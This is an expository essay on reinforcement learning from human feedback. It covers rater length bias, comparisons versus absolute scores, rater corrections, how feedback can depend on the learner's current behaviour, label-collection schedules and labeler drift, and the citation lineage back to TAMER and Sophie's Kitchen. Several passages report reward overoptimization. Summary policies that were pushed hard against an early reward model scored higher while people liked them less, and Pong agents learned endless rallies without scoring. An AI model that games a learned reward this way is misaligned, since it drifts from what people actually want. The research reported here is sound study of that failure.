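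A bias that favours one response over the other does not cancel out when raters compare the two. Raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study tended to prefer longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's gain from human feedback over ordinary supervised training. This bias was stronger in the reward model. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

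The researchers used comparisons in 2017 mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also tested a reward model that learned from each clip's exact total reward. In the robot tasks, it did much worse than one that learned from comparisons, probably because the totals varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

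### Hints and corrections

Raters who judge a finished response also have little opportunity to give anticipatory feedback, which is meant to guide what happens next. When players in Sophie's Kitchen rewarded an empty bowl, the robot could still pick it up. A rater who reads a complete summary is too late to influence how that summary is written.

A rater can use a comparison to hint at what the language model should do next. Suppose one answer to a mathematics problem uses the right method but contains a small mistake, and another reaches the right number by guessing. The rater may choose the first because it is a better start. The reward model then learns that the whole answer was better, including the mistake, and has no record of what the rater wanted the language model to do next.

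Both teams suggested richer feedback. Ouyang and colleagues proposed letting raters edit responses or write critiques. Stiennon and colleagues proposed edits, demonstrations and explanations of why a rater preferred one summary over another. An edit shows what the model should have written, and the players were trying to send the same kind of message when they clicked on the bowl.

Stiennon and colleagues had collected some edits, but used them to test the reward model rather than to train it. They asked raters to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. A designer could use such pairs for training without changing the formula, by treating the edited summary as the preferred one. The designer could also use the correction directly, by training the language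 model to produce the edited text.

Ouyang and colleagues did give people one way to instruct the model. Before the ranking stage, raters wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate those responses. Like the guidance channel in Sophie's Kitchen, this let people show what they wanted as well as judge the results. Unlike a correction, though, a demonstration written beforehand does not respond to a particular mistake.

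### What raters know about the learner

A rater can compare a response with the model's usual behaviour only if she knows what that behaviour is. The screenshots that Ouyang and colleagues published show the prompt, the responses and the rating form, but nothing about what the model did before.

Stiennon and colleagues' raters judged summaries from 20 versions of the model over the project, rather than following a single learner. Some versions differed only in how the researchers selected the output. About 41% of the comparisons were between two summaries from the same version, 44% were between a model's summary and a human-written one, and the rest were between different versions.

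In the same study, raters gave absolute scores against a standard that did not depend on the learner. Under the guide for overall quality, they were to give a high score if it was hard to find ways to improve the summary, and a low score if there were many. Such a score measures how far a summary falls short of the best possible one, so it is closer to regret than to A^π. A rater who follows the guide has no reason to score the same summary lower as the model improves.

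Experienced raters may still form expectations about what a model usually does. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, and they held conversations with the model themselves, which gave them a good opportunity to learn its habits. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, watching one other player beforehand was enough to change how people rated a game. So language-model raters may judge a response against the learner's habits, though they have less basis for doing so than dog trainers do.

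### One answer with scores of +1 and −1

If raters did judge this way, absolute scores from different stages of training could cancel out. Suppose a rater scores each answer as its quality minus that of the model's usual answer. The model usually gives poor answers in the first round and good ones after more training, but sometimes gives a middling answer in both rounds. The table shows the rater's scores if the middling answer appears equally often in each.

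| | Quality | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 1 | 0 | Does not appear | 0 |
| Middling answer | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Good answer | 3 | Does not appear | 0 | 0 |

A reward model fitted to the pooled scores learns 0 for the middling answer, which hides the change in her verdict. It also learns 0 for the other two, so it cannot distinguish a good answer from a poor one. All her scores were honest, and more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

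Now suppose she compares two answers from the same round. The model's usual quality is subtracted from both scores, so it makes no difference to the comparison:

round 1: middling − poor = (2 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 1

round 2: good − middling = (3 − 3) − (2 − 3) = 1

A reward model that fits both comparisons could score the answers −1, 0 and +1. It ranks the good answer above the poor one, although the rater never saw them together.

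She could also safely compare answers from different rounds if she read them side by side and judged both by the same standard. But comparing her old scores can rank the answers wrongly. In the table, the middling answer's +1 from round 1 would beat the good answer's 0 from round 2. Ji and Chen avoided most of this problem by pairing only scores given within the same five seconds. Methods such as KTO, which learn from separate marks of approval and disapproval, lack this protection.

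Comparing two answers does not cancel out a change in raters' standards that affects the answers differently. Suppose most early answers are clumsy, and 70% of raters prefer a fluent answer with a small factual error to a clumsy but correct one. Later, when nearly every answer is fluent, raters care more about accuracy, and only 30% choose the fluent answer with the error. A reward model trained on equal numbers of early and late choices will score the two answers equally.

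### Why researchers collect new labels

Developers often collect new comparisons as a language model improves. The reason they give is distributional shift, rather than rising standards. A reward model learns from examples of the language model's writing. As training changes that writing, the reward model may make wrong predictions about text unlike those examples.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives this reason for collecting labels throughout training. If N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the final number and p is the fraction of training completed, the schedule is

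labels so far = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − p)²]

Halfway through training, people have provided 75% of the labels that will be collected during training. These new labels were important for summarisation, but not for simpler tasks that only required a particular writing style.

In the 2017 robot experiments, the researchers also collected labels at a decreasing rate. A quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the labelling rate had halved after 2 million frames. To check whether the later labels were necessary, the researchers trained some agents only on comparisons collected at the beginning. These agents did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

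In this test, a program provided the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The labelling standard could not rise, but a reward model that relied on early labels still failed. The failure must therefore have come from unfamiliar behaviour, and it would occur even with perfectly consistent human raters.

Stiennon and colleagues saw a related failure with human raters. They trained several models to maximise an early version of their reward model, some much more aggressively than others. Moderate training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less, even as the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

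One could distinguish distributional shift from policy-dependent feedback by asking people to judge an old response again. Under distributional shift, they would give the same verdict, so the old label is still correct and the reward model only needs more examples. If feedback depends on the learner's policy, they might change their verdict, and the old label would be out of date.

Stiennon and colleagues treated old labels as still correct. They alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The Atari experiments kept only the most recent 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence. The researchers wanted the reward model to keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour, but discarding old labels would also help if raters had changed their minds. Knox and Stone had given recent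 feedback more weight in TAMER for that second reason.

Some projects did not refresh their labels continuously. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons came from models trained on demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. *Llama 2* describes collecting preferences over time and using them to train progressively better versions of the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the need to collect preferences on the current model's own responses as one of two main challenges, along with the cost and complexity of collecting them.

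### Evidence about raters' standards

Stiennon and colleagues checked for "labeler drift", in which raters' criteria gradually shift as they gain experience and as new people join. In most batches, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only on demonstrations, and tracked how often raters chose each kind. The proportion stayed roughly constant, within noise.

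This is some evidence that raters' priorities were stable, but the test could not detect a uniform rise in standards. If a rater's scores for the two kinds of summary fell from 5 and 4 to 3 and 2 over several months, she would still prefer the same one by the same margin. Such a change does not harm a reward model trained on comparisons, so the test suited its purpose.

The test may also have missed small changes in priorities, since raters agreed with each other on only 72% of comparisons in the training data. The researchers discussed difficult cases with raters, showed them their disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. This supervision may have kept the raters' standards from drifting.

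Researchers can also change the standards that raters apply. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions during the project, so raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A change like this can reverse which of two responses a rater prefers, and it doesn't depend on how good the learner has become.

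A better test of policy-dependent feedback would hide the same set of old responses among new ones at regular intervals. One group of raters would judge a model that improves, while another would judge a model that stays the same. If only the first group scored the old responses lower over time, the model's improvement would be the likely cause, because fatigue or experience should affect both groups.

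### What the papers cite

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites two papers by Knox and Stone on learning from human reward, Knox's doctoral thesis, and work by MacGlashan and colleagues, but not Thomaz and Breazeal. It compares its algorithm with the earlier ones but does not discuss what the earlier work found about how people give feedback. It says that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings. It objects that MacGlashan and colleagues' agent learns only while a person is giving feedback, which would take far too long in Atari games.

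One of the cited papers is Knox and Stone's 2013 report on tasks that never end, but the 2017 researchers removed early endings for a different reason.

Arumugam and colleagues later called the 2017 method "TAMER-inspired". The 2017 paper says that its algorithm and its way of collecting comparisons most closely follow other work on preferences. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), cites Knox and Stone's 2009 paper as an example of "policy feedback" and lists preferences between trajectories as a separate approach.

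Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues cite none of the three groups, though some people on the teams probably knew the work. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, is an author of both later papers. Two of his 2017 coauthors also worked on the later papers, Dario Amodei on the one about summaries and Jan Leike on the one about instructions. Both papers cite the 2017 paper, so readers can still trace the method back to TAMER and COACH, but they won't find Sophie's Kitchen directly through its reference list.
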